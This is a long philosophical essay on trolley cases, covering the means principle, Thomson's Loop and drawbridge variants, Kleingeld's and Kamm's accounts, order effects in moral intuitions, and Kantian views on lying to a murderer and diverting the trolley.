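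Quinn could insist that the harm must come from the same feature of Sam's involvement that served Jack's purpose. Jack needed Sam to be out of the library, whereas the accident came from the drive. But Fischer and colleagues point out that the bomber could then say he needed only the appearance of death. The pusher could say she needed only something bulky on the track, and the problem of closeness would return.

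A better remedy, which Fischer and colleagues also consider, is to require that the agent foresee the harm. Jack had no idea that Sam would die, while the pusher knows that the trolley will kill the man. Quinn's doctrine then condemns pushing the man but not pulling the lever, and we don't have to decide exactly what the pusher intends.

Another of McMahan's objections concerns whether intentions matter by themselves. Suppose you send your uncle out to the car because you hope to inherit his money. There is a one-in-a-million chance that lightning will strike him, and it does. You asked him for the same favour as before and exposed him to the same tiny risk, but McMahan thinks your intention transforms the morality of what you did. Quinn cannot agree, because you still haven't violated any of your uncle's rights.

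### The switchman who hates

The same question arises with a switchman who knows that turning the trolley will save the five, but turns it only because he hates the workman on the side track and wants him dead.

The doctrine of double effect condemns the act of a man who turns the trolley out of hatred, because he intends the death. A view that objects to using people as means condemns the man but not his act, provided that turning the trolley is otherwise justified. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, his hatred affects how blameworthy he is, not whether the act is permissible. Kleingeld's version of the means principle refers to the agent's reasoning, but she can treat him like Kant's self-interested shopkeeper, whose maxim is bad although his action is permissible.

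The legal philosopher Victor Tadros defends an intention-based reading of the means principle but admits that it has odd consequences. If the switchman asked you whether he may pull the lever, you would have to answer that it depends on why he wants to. And if his intentions were worse than yours but he was better with switches, it would be strange to hold him back so that you could try to turn the trolley yourself, with less chance of saving the five.

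Tadros nevertheless thinks the switchman acts wrongly. Walen, in *Wrongdoing Without Motives* (2013), replies that this would make him at least as bad as the person who topples a man off the bridge, and perhaps worse, since she is trying to save lives. Walen thinks toppling the man is murder, while the switchman is exploiting a moral loophole, which is odious but not murder. Even the harshest hate-crime laws, Walen points out, increase the punishment for acts that are already crimes and do not make a lawful act criminal because the person who did it was full of hatred.

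Tadros suggested to Walen that the switchman's wrong is less serious because a decent person could have done the same kind of thing, whereas nobody could topple the man without intending harm. Walen answers that the decent person and the switchman cause the death in the same way but have quite different intentions. If we need to look at the causes to see why the switchman is not a murderer, the intention-based view depends on the rival causal view.

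In *Acts, intentions, and moral permissibility*, William FitzPatrick (2003) argues that such objections misunderstand the doctrine of double effect. He distinguishes types of act from particular performances of them, and uses this distinction to formulate the doctrine so that permissibility does not depend on the agent's character. This makes the doctrine more plausible, but it means giving up the claim that the switchman's hatred makes it impermissible for him to turn the trolley.

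Quinn's revision faces the same problem. The switchman is a direct agent because he deliberately sends the trolley at the workman, and he does so because the collision serves his purpose. Reibetanz (1998), in *A problem for the doctrine of double effect*, objects that people can act permissibly for the same reasons Quinn finds offensive, so those reasons can't make an act wrong.

The use-based verdict seems better here. The five people on the track need somebody to turn the trolley just as much even though the only person near the lever is a brute. McMahan's case of the uncle is harder, but one can say something similar. Asking a man to close some car windows is harmless enough, and we can still condemn the nephew for hoping that it will kill him.

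### A volunteer, a trapdoor and a backpack

Changing the details of Footbridge helps show which ones matter. Suppose first that the man offers his life for the five but cannot climb over the railing, and asks the bystander to push him. She still uses and needs him to save the five, but if she would not have pushed him without his consent, she does not use him *merely* as a means. A Kantian might separately object that the man has a duty to himself not to make the offer.

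The four traditional conditions do not mention consent. If the bystander intends harm when she pushes an unwilling man, she also intends it when she pushes a willing one. Defenders of double effect have a similar difficulty with a soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save his friends. They usually say that he intends to shield them and only foresees his death. Kagan points out that if somebody else shoved the soldier onto the grenade, we would certainly say that person intended the harm. The soldier's body protects his friends in the same way in both cases, so it is hard to see why he would not also intend the harm when he jumps. The obvious difference is that only the soldier who jumps chose to die. Quinn can take account of this, because a volunteer gives up the right that a push would otherwise violate.

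Suppose the man is unwilling again, but is standing on a trapdoor that the bystander can open with a lever. She never touches him, and her hand moves as it would to turn the trolley. But she would drop him for the same reason that she would push him, so neither the means principle nor the doctrine of double effect permits it. Most people still think it would be wrong, though Simon Fitzpatrick notes that they object somewhat less than they do to pushing him. A deontologist can allow that shoving someone is a small wrong in itself. But if dropping him through the trapdoor is also impermissible, the shove can't be the main reason for leaving him alone. The main reason is that the bystander's plan depends on using him and he hasn't agreed to it.

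Writers now often give the man a heavy backpack instead of a heavy body, to avoid making fun of fat people. This changes the case if the backpack comes off, because the bystander can then throw it onto the track by itself and take only the man's property. If she can't remove it, Kleingeld says, pushing the backpack counts as pushing the man, and she still uses him merely as a means.

By Thomson's test, however, the bystander does not use the man on the footbridge any more than she uses the workman on the side track. If the man vanished and left his backpack on the bridge, she could throw it over and save the five without killing anyone, so she does not need him. Yet throwing him off the bridge still seems wrong. A deontologist who thinks so must either accept Kleingeld's broader account of using a person or appeal to something else, such as the man's right not to be thrown in front of a trolley.

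## The looping track: a test of the rule against using people

Under the means principle, pushing the man differs morally from pulling the lever because only the pusher uses her victim. In 1985 Thomson devised a case, now called Loop, to show that this explanation can't be right.

In Switch, the two tracks lead away from each other, but in Loop they curve round and join, so a trolley on the side track would come back towards the five people from the other direction. The workman on the side track is heavy enough for his body to stop the trolley before it reaches them. If the bystander does nothing, the trolley will kill the five, and their bodies will stop it before it reaches the workman.

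In Thomson's layout, the five protect the workman, because without them the trolley would go round the loop and hit him from behind. Michael Costa argued that this protection is part of why the bystander may turn the trolley onto him. Otsuka (2008), in *Double Effect, Triple Effect and the Trolley Problem*, removes this protection by supposing that, without the five, the trolley would continue harmlessly down the main line.

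Thomson's argument has two premises and two conclusions:

1. The bystander in Loop may turn the trolley.
2. If she turns it, she uses the workman merely as a means, just as she would use the man on the footbridge if she pushed him.
3. So it is sometimes permissible to use a person merely as a means.
4. So the fact that the bystander uses the man on the footbridge can't be what makes it wrong to push him.

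Thomson supported premise 1 by comparing Loop with Switch. She admitted that some people feel more uneasy about turning the trolley in Loop, but she did not believe that an "extra bit of track" could make a major moral difference. The comparison doesn't support the premise for anyone who thinks, as Thomson herself did by 2008, that the bystander may not turn the trolley even in Switch.

Thomson supported premise 2 with her test of imagining that the victim disappears. Without the workman, the bystander in Loop could not save the five, just as the surgeon could not save his patients without the healthy man. Thomson said that you use someone *only if* you could not have succeeded without him, which leaves open whether you can need a person without using him. But she thought that no plausible account of using a person would apply to the surgeon and not to the bystander in Loop.

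Loop poses the same problem for the doctrine of double effect, since the bystander seems to intend the trolley to hit the workman. Thomson's theory of redirected threats permitted turning the trolley in both Switch and Loop.

### A drawbridge beyond the workman

Kleingeld makes the problem harder by adding a drawbridge to the loop, between the workman and the five. When the bridge is up, the trolley can't reach the five from behind, so the case is like Switch. When it is down, the case is Loop. If the bystander uses the workman in Loop but not in Switch, then whether turning the trolley counts as using him depends on whether the bridge is down.

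Yet the trolley never reaches the bridge, because it hits the workman and stops. The five survive whatever the bridge's position. In 2016 Thomson wrote that it would be "thoroughly odd" if the rightness of turning the trolley depended on whether the loop was connected. If it did, a bystander who couldn't see the bridge would have to find out its position before she knew whether she was allowed to save the five.

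One could reply that the bridge affects what the five depend on for their safety. When it is up, they are safe as soon as the trolley leaves their track. When it is down, they are safe only because the trolley hits the workman. This difference is real, but it is hard to believe it matters enough to justify letting five people die.

### Leaving the lever alone

Some philosophers accept that result and reject premise 1. *Kantian Trolleyology* (Kahn 2024) describes three versions of the means principle that Samuel Kerstein has considered. In the first, an agent who uses a person must be able to reasonably believe that he can stop her by refusing; in the second, that he would consent; and in the third, that he can share her end. Kerstein thinks that the bystander in Loop could not reasonably believe any of these things about the workman, so she must not turn the trolley. In Switch she does not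 use the workman, so the principle does not apply.

Otsuka also rejects the premise. One argument he gives uses John Martin Fischer's case of a ramp that would send the trolley up to hit the man on the bridge. Otsuka agrees with Fischer that it can't matter morally whether a train goes "to the right or upward". If so, a bystander who may turn the trolley in Loop may also send it up the ramp. But running a trolley into a man on a bridge seems no better than dropping him in front of it.

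Thomson asked how an extra bit of track could make a moral difference between Switch and Loop. We can ask the same question about each small change in a series that leads from Loop to Footbridge. Anyone who permits pulling the lever in Switch but forbids pushing the man in Footbridge has to say that one of these small differences matters, and it could be the extra track.

The public is also much more divided over Loop than over the other cases. Otsuka cites an online survey by the psychologist Marc Hauser, in which about 90 per cent of respondents thought it permissible to turn the trolley in Switch and about 90 per cent thought it impermissible to shove the man off the bridge. They split roughly evenly on a case modelled on Loop. Most of the moral philosophers whose views Otsuka knew thought it permissible to turn the trolley in Loop.

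Paul Guyer's reading of Kant would support those philosophers. On his view, making humanity an end may require us to preserve as many human beings as possible, even if we must sacrifice some. Kahn objects that this would also allow the bystander to push the man off the bridge. Guyer could add that we must not use anyone merely as a means to save the greater number, but then he would have to forbid turning the trolley in Loop, unless he could show that the bystander does not use the workman.

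### Acting because of a harm

Kamm accepts that the bystander may turn the trolley in Loop, but denies that the bystander intends to hit the workman. Liao (2008) sets out Kamm's argument in *The Loop Case and Kamm's Doctrine of Triple Effect*. The doctrine of double effect distinguishes harms we intend from harms we only foresee. Kamm's doctrine of triple effect adds a third possibility, that we do something *because* it will have a certain effect, but not *in order to* produce that effect.

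In Kamm's example, you want to give a party for fun, but you won't if you will have to clean up alone. You expect your friends to feel indebted and therefore to help clean up. You give the party because they will feel indebted, but your aim is to have fun, not to make them feel indebted.

In Kamm's view, the bystander in Loop is in a similar position. She turns the trolley to stop it from hitting the five from the front. This creates a new problem, since the trolley could come round and hit them from behind, but the workman's body will stop it. The bystander turns the trolley because it will hit him, but not in order to hit him.

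Kamm supports this with three signs of intention taken from the philosopher Michael Bratman. If you intend a result, you look for ways to bring it about, you try another way if the first one fails, and you avoid plans that conflict with it. The bystander has not looked for ways to hit the workman. She need not be willing to give the trolley an extra push to make it hit him if it would otherwise jump over him. She could even turn the trolley and then try to pull him out of its way.

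Liao replies with another party example. Your mortal enemy asks you to pass a tray of nuts. He doesn't know that they contain something he is deathly allergic to, but you do, and you pass the tray. You were not looking for a way to kill him, and you will not try anything else if he decides not to eat the nuts, but you obviously intend his death.

The possible rescue is also weaker evidence than it seems, because turning the trolley makes sense only if the rescue may fail. If the bystander expected to get the workman off the track in time, she would expect the trolley to go round the loop and kill the five.

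The biggest difficulty is that Kamm takes the bystander's aim to be saving the five from being hit from the front. As Liao points out, a trolley that hits them from behind is just as lethal, so the bystander's aim must be to stop it from hitting them at all. The mess in Kamm's example exists only because you gave the party, whereas the trolley was going to kill the five anyway. Otsuka adds that turning the trolley reduces the danger to the five only if it hits the workman.

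Liao also doubts that Kamm's distinction would matter morally even if it applied. Suppose you invite a rich friend to an expensive restaurant because you enjoy his company. You wouldn't go if you had to pay, but you know he will insist on paying. You aren't inviting him to get a free dinner, but you still seem to be taking advantage of him. Similarly, the bystander may be taking advantage of the workman's being on the track even if she doesn't turn the trolley to hit him. Kamm herself raised several problems for the doctrine of triple effect and did not endorse it without qualification.

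### Tili and Manuela

Kleingeld takes up Thomson's challenge to find an account of using a person that applies to the surgeon but not to the bystander in Loop. In her account, whether an agent uses someone depends on the agent's reasoning, not on whether that person's body turns out to be necessary. She therefore thinks that two bystanders in Loop could pull the same lever and only one of them would be using the workman.

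Kleingeld calls them Tili and Manuela. Both know that the workman's body will stop the trolley, and neither has his consent. They act on different maxims:

- **Tili** will save more lives rather than fewer when she has to choose, even if this means using people without their consent.
- **Manuela** will also save more lives rather than fewer, provided that she does not use anyone without their consent.

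Tili sees a heavy man who could stop the trolley, and she turns it towards him so that he will stop it. She uses him merely as a means, and she would also push a man off the footbridge.

Manuela reasons that five people will die if she leaves the trolley alone and one will die if she turns it, so she turns it. She predicts that the trolley will stop when it hits the workman, but according to Kleingeld this prediction doesn't make him a means in her reasoning. She could have made the same prediction before she noticed the five people. In the footbridge case, she would not push the man.

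Kleingeld supports this by considering a bystander who does nothing in Loop. The bodies of the five then stop the trolley and save the workman, who would have died if the five had not been there (at least on Thomson's original layout). Yet Thomson denied that such a bystander uses the five, and Kerstein agrees. Kleingeld argues that if a bystander can rely on the five to stop the trolley without using them, Manuela can do the same with the workman.

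This still leaves Tili, who uses the workman merely as a means. If turning the trolley in Loop is permissible, it seems that she may do so, and Thomson's argument would go through. Kleingeld answers by distinguishing the moral status of an action from that of the maxim behind it. She relies on two principles:

- A permissible action is still permissible when someone performs it on a bad maxim.
- An action is impermissible if people can perform it only on bad maxims.

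Kant's shopkeeper, who charges the proper price only out of self-interest, illustrates the first principle. Kamm does not rely on Kant's theory of maxims, but she similarly holds that a driver may turn the trolley even if his only aim is to kill an enemy on the other track.

Kleingeld can now distinguish Loop from Footbridge. Nobody can push the man to save the five without using him merely as a means, so pushing him is impermissible. Manuela can turn the trolley in Loop without using the workman, so the means principle does not rule out turning it. If turning it is permissible, Tili may turn it too, although her maxim is still wrong. The drawbridge makes it possible for someone like Tili to turn the trolley in order to use the workman, but it does not affect whether turning it is permissible.

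Kleingeld suspects turning the trolley is permissible in Loop, but she does not try to prove it. She also thinks her account explains why philosophers disagree about the case. Those who imagine someone like Manuela compare it to Switch, while those who imagine someone like Tili compare it to Footbridge.

### Could a pusher reason like Manuela?

Kahn (2021) objects in *Kant and the trolley* that this answer begs the question. Manuela's maxim is not to use anyone without consent. But Thomson had argued that turning the trolley in Loop uses the workman, so someone with this maxim should not turn it. Kleingeld can't show that Manuela avoids using the workman just by giving her a maxim against it.

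In his later paper, Kahn considers how Kleingeld might reply. She could say she is only supposing that someone in Manuela's position could reasonably think this way, and that this does not assume Thomson is wrong. Kahn does not think this helps. Kleingeld says that pushing the man necessarily uses him because his body is what will stop the trolley. In Loop, too, the bystander can save the five only if the trolley hits the one and stops.

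The man on the trapdoor makes the objection clearer. Suppose the bystander who can drop him in front of the trolley reasons, as Manuela does, that one person will die if she pulls the lever and five will die if she doesn't, so she pulls it. Kleingeld would surely say that the bystander uses the man, even though she considers only the number of deaths. Kleingeld needs to explain why the same is not true of Manuela.

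Kleingeld might answer that the workman is already on one of the two tracks, whereas the man on the bridge or the trapdoor is involved only because he could stop a trolley. But Manuela's decision depends on the workman's weight too. If the workman in Loop were thin, the trolley would kill him, go round and kill the five, so Manuela would not turn it. Kleingeld says we should judge Manuela by her reasoning in the actual case, not by what would happen if the workman were absent. But someone who pushed the man while thinking only about the number of deaths could give the same defence.

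Manuela can't claim that getting the trolley off the main track is enough to save the five, because in Loop it isn't. Kamm faced the same difficulty. Kleingeld has not given a good enough reason to think that Manuela doesn't use the workman, though Kahn's objection does not prove that she does.

### Judging the act by the maxim behind it

Kahn also rejects the way Kleingeld separates actions from maxims. Someone might push the man off the bridge on any of infinitely many maxims, and nobody can check them all. Kahn argues that if an action is impermissible only when every possible maxim for it is bad, we could never establish that any action is impermissible.

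This argument is less convincing. We don't need to examine the maxims of pushing the man to save the five one at a time if we can show that they all involve using him merely as a means. But it is hard to show this, and to show that the same reasoning does not apply to Loop.

Kahn interprets Kant as holding that a particular act is permissible if and only if the agent's actual maxim is permissible. On this view, Manuela may turn the trolley and Tili may not, if Kleingeld has described their reasoning correctly, even though they turn it in the same way and with the same results. Kahn points out that Kant's formula of universal law, another version of the categorical imperative, requires us to act only on a maxim that we can at the same time will as a universal law. Under this formula, we therefore judge an act by the maxim the agent is acting on.

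On this reading, general rules are about *types* of act. A type is permissible if people who perform it generally do so on permissible maxims. Kahn finds support in Kant's discussion of suicide, where Kant argues that suicide is wrong and then still asks whether someone may kill himself to avoid an unjust death sentence from his ruler. The question would be pointless if the general prohibition settled every case. Kahn can also say that charging the proper price is a permissible type of act, even though the shopkeeper does it on a bad maxim.

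We would then need to know a lot about human psychology to say whether turning the trolley in Loop is generally permissible. People in an emergency might panic or act out of habit, and their habits might come from good or bad maxims. Some might sincerely believe the workman would be willing to die for the five. Kahn thinks nobody has yet done the work needed to reach a verdict on any of the trolley cases.

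If he is right, Thomson assumed too quickly that turning the trolley in Loop is permissible, and Kleingeld concluded too quickly that pushing the man is not. But a bystander deciding what to do can't find out whether she may pull the lever by learning what usually motivates other people who pull it. She has to ask whether her own plan uses the workman, which is the question Kleingeld was trying to answer.

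### The case people see first

Thomson's argument also depends on whether people's judgments about Loop are good evidence. In *Putting the Trolley in Order*, Liao, Wiegmann and colleagues (2011) tested whether these judgments depend on which case people considered just before. According to the summary in *Are Intuitions About Moral Relevance Susceptible to Framing Effects?*, participants rated turning the trolley in Loop as less permissible if they had just considered pushing a man in front of it than if they had just considered Switch. Loop itself was the same for both groups, so a difference that seems morally irrelevant affected their answers. Liao and colleagues conclude that this undermines the use of intuitions about Loop as evidence.

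The result fits Kleingeld's suggestion that Loop can look like either of the other cases. Someone who has just read Switch may see Loop as a bystander turning a trolley away from five people, while someone who has just read about a push may see it as a bystander using a man's body to stop the trolley. The experiment shows that the order of the cases matters, but not that this is the reason.

Judgments about Switch can shift in the same way. In *Order effects in moral judgment*, Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel (2012) argue that order affects only judgments of acts people normally find acceptable, and only when the preceding case involves an act they find unacceptable. Their experiment largely confirmed this. Philosophical training does not seem to prevent these effects. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) report that, in their earlier work on several types of moral dilemma, philosophers' judgments had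 shifted with the order of the cases as much as other people's.

Thomson can't just reply that most philosophers agree with her about Loop, since many of them will have met the case in her paper, straight after a discussion of Switch. But besides appealing to intuition, she argued that the extra track makes no important difference, and pointing out that people's ratings change does not answer that argument. A defender of the means principle still has to explain why the track matters, or why turning the trolley in Loop does not use the workman.

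### One case against a principle

If the bystander may turn the trolley in Loop, and if she would be using the workman merely as a means, then it is not always wrong to use people merely as a means. Anyone who holds that it is always wrong must reject one of these premises.

Premise 1 is the weaker of the two. About half of Hauser's respondents rejected it, and people's judgments of it depend partly on what they have just read. But the great majority of his respondents condemned the push, as the means principle does. It would be strange to give up a principle that explains our most confident judgments because of a case we are much less sure about. Kerstein and Otsuka can reasonably say that turning the trolley in Loop is wrong, even though they have to accept an odd result about the drawbridge.

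The last step of Thomson's argument is also open to doubt. Even if using the workman does not make it wrong to turn the trolley in Loop, using the man on the bridge might still help to make it wrong to push him. Kagan argued similarly, in discussing Rachels's bathtub cases, that a factor need not make the same difference in every case. Liao notes that Quinn's version of double effect allows for this, since it makes direct agency harder to justify but not always wrong.

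But the bystander kills one person to save five in both Loop and Footbridge. If saving five lives justifies using the workman, it should also justify using the man on the bridge, unless pushing him is wrong for some other reason. Someone who accepts both of Thomson's premises and still condemns the push therefore needs another objection, such as Thomson's from 1985, that toppling a man off a bridge infringes his rights.

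## The murderer at the door: would Kant forbid pulling the lever?

The means principle does not tell the bystander in Switch what to do, because she doesn't use the workman. Kantians who look to the rest of Kant's ethics disagree about whether he would forbid her to pull the lever or require her to. Those who think he would forbid it often point to his notorious case of a murderer looking for his victim, in which Kant said it would be wrong to lie even to save an innocent man's life.

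In 1797 the French writer Benjamin Constant complained about a "German philosopher" who thought it would be a crime to lie to a murderer who asked whether our friend was hiding in our house. Kant replied the same year in *On a Supposed Right to Tell Lies from Benevolent Motives*. He had never published such a view before, according to Timmermann's *Bidding farewell to Kant's 'murderer at the door'* (2025), but he now defended it as his own.

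Augustine had already discussed the example, and it was a stock case in eighteenth-century debates. "We have ‘trolley cases’; they had ‘lying to murderers’", Timmermann writes. He adds that neither Constant nor Kant mentions a door. In versions from the time, the pursuer rushes in with his sword drawn. On Timmermann's reading, the pursuer also threatens to kill the householder unless he answers yes or no, so the householder can't protect his friend by keeping quiet.

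Constant thought that we owe the truth only to people who have a right to it, and that nobody has a right to a truth that injures others. Kant answered that truthfulness is an unconditional duty, which we owe to everyone.

### What is wrong with the lie

Kant accepted that the householder would not wrong the murderer by lying, since the murderer has no right to force an answer out of him. But he thought the householder would wrong humanity in general, because anyone who lies does what he can to make people's statements unreliable, and contracts depend on those statements. If the householder tells the truth and his friend dies, Kant says the truth harmed the friend by accident, and the householder did not wrong him.

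Suppose the householder says that his friend is not at home, and the friend has slipped out unnoticed. The murderer leaves, meets the friend outside and kills him. Kant thought a court could hold the householder responsible for the death, because if he had said what he believed, the neighbours might have caught the murderer while he searched the house. Kant also thought that if the householder told the truth, no court could blame him for anything that followed.

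The argument about contracts is weak, since people seem unlikely to stop trusting contracts because a man lied to a murderer. Timmermann calls the argument "woefully inadequate philosophically" and traces it to a pamphlet that the theologian Johann David Michaelis published in 1750.

Korsgaard offers a better explanation of what Kant says about responsibility. If you tell someone the truth, what he does next is up to him, but if you lie to control what he does, you take control of the outcome and so have to answer for it. This does not help the bystander who leaves the lever alone, because a trolley can't decide anything and so she isn't leaving the decision to somebody else.

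### Softening the verdict

Many Kantians have tried to show that Kant need not have condemned the lie. Korsgaard begins with the formula of universal law, under which we may act only on a maxim that we can also will as a universal law. On her reading, a maxim fails this test if the act would no longer achieve its purpose once everybody did it. A false promise to repay a loan fails because nobody would lend money if everyone who needed it made such promises.

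Korsgaard argues that the lie to the murderer passes the formula of universal law as long as he hides what he is planning. He assumes the householder doesn't know he is a murderer, so he will believe the answer even if everybody lies to murderers. Timmermann objects that the murderer in the traditional example hides nothing, and asks why we should be allowed to lie to a deceitful murderer but not to an honest one. *Kantian Maxims and Lying* rejects even Korsgaard's limited permission, arguing that the formula does commit Kant to his strict view.

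Korsgaard thinks the formula of humanity condemns every lie, so she proposes special principles for dealing with evil. She follows the model of John Rawls's theory of justice, in which he first describes a perfectly just society, then asks what we should do when people or circumstances fall short of it. In our world, Korsgaard says, the householder may refuse to let the murderer use his honesty as a tool. His duty to help his friend and his respect for himself also give him reasons to lie.

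Kant said something similar in his early lectures, where he called a lie told in such circumstances "a weapon of defense". But Timmermann thinks Kant later changed his mind. In the 1770s Kant held that a liar breaks a tacit agreement to exchange information, which leaves room for exceptions. By the 1790s he regarded truthfulness as a duty speakers owe to themselves and allowed no exceptions.

Even if the householder may lie to the murderer, it doesn't follow that the bystander may pull the lever. The householder would be resisting a man who is trying to use him, whereas the workman whom the diverted trolley would kill isn't trying to do anything to anyone.

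### Why duties cannot conflict

Foot described the tram driver as facing a conflict between two duties. In the *Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), Kant denied that duties can conflict. A duty makes an act morally necessary, and two acts that exclude each other can't both be necessary. The "grounds of obligation" can conflict, however, and then the stronger ground prevails.

Kant says almost nothing about what these grounds of obligation are, as Schmidt (2022) notes in *Kant on Trolleys and Autonomous Driving*. She discusses Jan Joerden's example of a father who can save only one of his two drowning sons. According to Joerden, the father has one duty, to help his children, but two grounds of obligation, one for each boy. Since he cannot save both, he has no duty to save both.

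These grounds resemble Ross's prima facie duties, which other duties can outweigh. However, *Can Kant tell us what to do?* (2023) argues that Ross's approach is foreign to Kant, for whom anything that does not bind us is not a duty.

Schmidt uses the distinction between perfect and imperfect duties, which she calls narrow and wide, to explain why duties never conflict:

- **Two perfect duties** cannot conflict, because each only tells us not to do something. A person can refrain from murder and from theft at the same time.
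- **Two imperfect duties** cannot conflict, because they require us to adopt ends, not to perform particular acts. Someone who spends the afternoon helping a stranger can show gratitude to an old benefactor another day.
- **A perfect and an imperfect duty** cannot conflict, because we can serve the end in some way that does not break the perfect duty.

The first of these claims is doubtful. Keeping a promise is a perfect duty too, and it usually means doing something. A person might find that she can keep a promise only by lying.

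### The case for leaving the lever alone

Schmidt, who discusses trolleys to work out how a Kantian would program driverless cars, thinks Kant would forbid the bystander to pull the lever. She has a perfect duty not to kill the workman and an imperfect duty to help people in need. The imperfect duty doesn't require her to help these five people by killing someone, so she must let them die. Mahon (2021) independently reaches the same verdict in *Murderer At The Switch*. He says imperfect duties have perfect duties "built in" as exceptions.

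The five will be dead in a minute, so the bystander can't help them some other day. Schmidt argues that she still has latitude, because the latitude belongs to the general duty to help, even if only one act would fulfil that duty on a particular occasion. If you see a child drowning and nothing counts against saving her, you have to save her. In Switch, the workman's life does count against saving the five. This argument is reasonable, but it depends entirely on whether the bystander has a strict duty not to kill him.

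Unlike Foot, Schmidt thinks the tram driver must not turn either. She compares him with a careful motorist who can't avoid hitting a boy who suddenly cycles across the road. The boy dies, but we wouldn't say that the motorist killed him in a morally relevant sense. The tram driver can steer away, but Schmidt answers that he has no *permissible* alternative to staying on course, so he does not kill the five in that sense. This assumes that he may not turn, which Foot would deny.

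Mahon also argues that a bystander who pulls the lever infringes the workman's right to life, while one who leaves it alone infringes nobody's rights, because the five have no right to her help. Mahon borrows an example from Thomson, in which a boy eats a whole box of chocolates in front of his little brother. If the box belongs to both of them, he treats his brother unjustly. If it is his own, he is greedy and callous but not unjust. In the same way, Mahon thinks that a bystander who would not pull the lever even if the side track were empty would be "indecent", but would infringe no rights.

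In 1985, however, Thomson accepted that the bystander may infringe the workman's right and still thought she could pull the lever. Mahon says Kant clearly would not have agreed. He also argues from the case of the murderer that if Kant would not let us lie to save a friend, surely he would not let us kill one person to save five.

This inference is open to question because, as Schmidt points out, Kant was in one respect stricter about lying than about killing. He allowed people to kill unjust attackers and states to execute murderers. We would still need to know why he thought it wrong to kill the innocent, and whether his reason applies to the lever. Anyone who thinks the householder should lie also has little reason to trust an argument that starts from Kant's view that lying would be wrong. Schmidt aims only to show what a Kantian position looks like, not that the bystander must leave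 the lever alone.

### Looking for the strict duty

The formula of humanity might ground a strict duty not to kill the workman. Mahon thinks the bystander uses the workman merely as a means. He bases his account of murder on Kant's view that a man who kills himself to escape misery uses himself merely as a means to a tolerable life. Similarly, Mahon says, a surgeon who kills one patient for his organs puts other people's tolerable lives above the victim's humanity.

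Kahn replies that the surgeon would be a murderer even if his patients' lives turned out to be intolerable. A bystander might also care only about how many people live, not how well. Mahon further argues that because the bystander infringes the workman's right, she uses him. But one can infringe a person's rights without using him, as Foot's rescuer would by driving over the man trapped on the road.

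Schmidt grants that the bystander does not use the workman in the ordinary sense, but argues that killing him fails to treat him as an end, which requires respecting his dignity. Kahn objects that Kant derives strict duties from the means principle, and only imperfect duties from the requirement to treat people as ends. If the bystander doesn't use the workman, Kahn argues, she can't be violating a strict duty.

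That objection is not decisive, because Schumski's reckless driver uses nobody and still has no latitude about whether to stop. Kahn's other objection, that Schmidt's argument is circular, is harder to answer. Schmidt says that pulling the lever fails to respect the workman because the duty not to kill is strict, so she can't use that lack of respect to show that the duty is strict.

### Testing a maxim of diverting

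The formula of universal law might provide a more independent argument. Schmidt first tests the maxim of leaving the lever alone to avoid killing an innocent person, while knowing that five others will die. She finds no obvious contradiction in everyone acting on it. She then tests the opposite maxim, pulling the lever to save the five while knowing that this will kill one innocent person, and finds no convincing contradiction there either. One could say that this maxim contradicts the prohibition on killing the innocent, but she admits that this would be circular.

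The maxim of diverting the trolley also seems to pass Korsgaard's version of the test. False promises stop working if everyone makes them, but turning a trolley away from five people still saves them no matter how many other bystanders do the same.

Kant also thought that we can imagine some maxims as universal laws but cannot rationally *will* them as such. His example is a maxim of never helping anyone, since each of us will sometimes need help. *Can Kant tell us what to do?* argues that diverting the trolley and not diverting it both fail this second test, because a rational agent cannot will a maxim that explicitly calls for or allows the death of other rational beings. On this view, the only acceptable maxim is to strive to save everyone. For example, a bystander might turn the trolley hoping that the five will warn the workman, or leave it alone and call someone who can help.

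That might be good advice in a real emergency, but in Switch there is no time for a warning and nobody else to call. A bystander who wants to save all six people must either pull the lever or leave it alone, and she can't tell from her maxim which to do. The paper accepts this and says Kant's ethics cannot resolve such cases without more information about the circumstances.

### Two men and a plank

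Kant's remarks about a shipwreck are better evidence for a strict duty not to kill. In a case traditionally attributed to the Greek philosopher Carneades, a drowning man pushes another off a plank that can support only one of them. Kant says that the man does wrong, but that the law cannot punish him because the threat of execution would not deter someone who will otherwise drown at once.

Kant would not punish the man, but that does not mean he thought the killing was permissible. Mertens (2017), in *Emergencies and Criminal Law in Kant's Legal Philosophy*, lists the plank case and duels among at least four situations in which Kant thought a killing should not lead to the death penalty. In a passage that Schmidt quotes, Kant says it is "an unconditional duty" not to kill someone who is neither wronging me nor endangering my life.

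The man who takes the plank doesn't use his victim, who is just in the way. Kant therefore seems to have accepted a strict duty not to kill the innocent that applies even when the killer uses nobody. Schmidt's verdict depends on this duty, so the plank case supports her verdict much better than the murderer case does. But it shows only that Kant believed in the duty, not that he could derive it from his principles.

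The plank case also differs from the lever case in ways that might matter. The drowning man saves only himself, so we can't infer from it what Kant would say about killing one person to save five. He also takes away the thing keeping his victim alive, whereas the bystander redirects an existing danger. But the bystander's own life is not at risk, so unlike him, she can't claim that fear of death exempts her from punishment.

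### Preserving as many people as possible

In *Kant* (2006), Guyer reaches the opposite verdict. In his version of Switch, a van carrying a family of six is stuck on one track and a car carrying one person is stuck on the other. In a passage Mahon quotes, Guyer says it is "not merely permissible but even obligatory" to send the train towards the car. He argues that deciding to leave the switch alone is just as much an action as throwing it, and that if humanity is always an end, we should preserve as many human beings as we can.

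Guyer finds support in notes from Kant's lectures that discuss the suicide of the Roman leader Cato. The notes suggest that the suicide might have been permissible if Cato wanted to encourage the Romans to defend their freedom. Guyer infers that Kant might accept one person's death for the sake of many others.

Kahn warns that Kant's students wrote these notes up after the lectures. He also suggests another reading, in which Cato was permitted to kill himself because his enemies would otherwise have captured and tortured him, and used him as an example to make the Romans submit. Even if Guyer is right about the passage, the workman, unlike Cato, has not chosen to die.

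Kahn's footbridge objection also applies here, because Guyer's reasoning would permit the push unless he added the means principle as a separate limit. Even then, he would be treating humanity as something to increase, whereas Kant describes it as a limit on how we pursue our ends. *Can Kant tell us what to do?* makes a similar objection to David Cummiskey, who also thinks Kant's principles can require us to sacrifice some people for others. On its reading of Kant, an act is right if every rational being could accept it, and leaving more rational beings alive does not make it right.

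Schmidt goes further and denies that five people have greater worth than one. Kant contrasts dignity with price, and she takes him to mean that we cannot add up the dignity of different people. She thinks this applies even when nobody has to kill, so if you are at sea and can reach either five people in distress or ten, Kant would let you choose the five.

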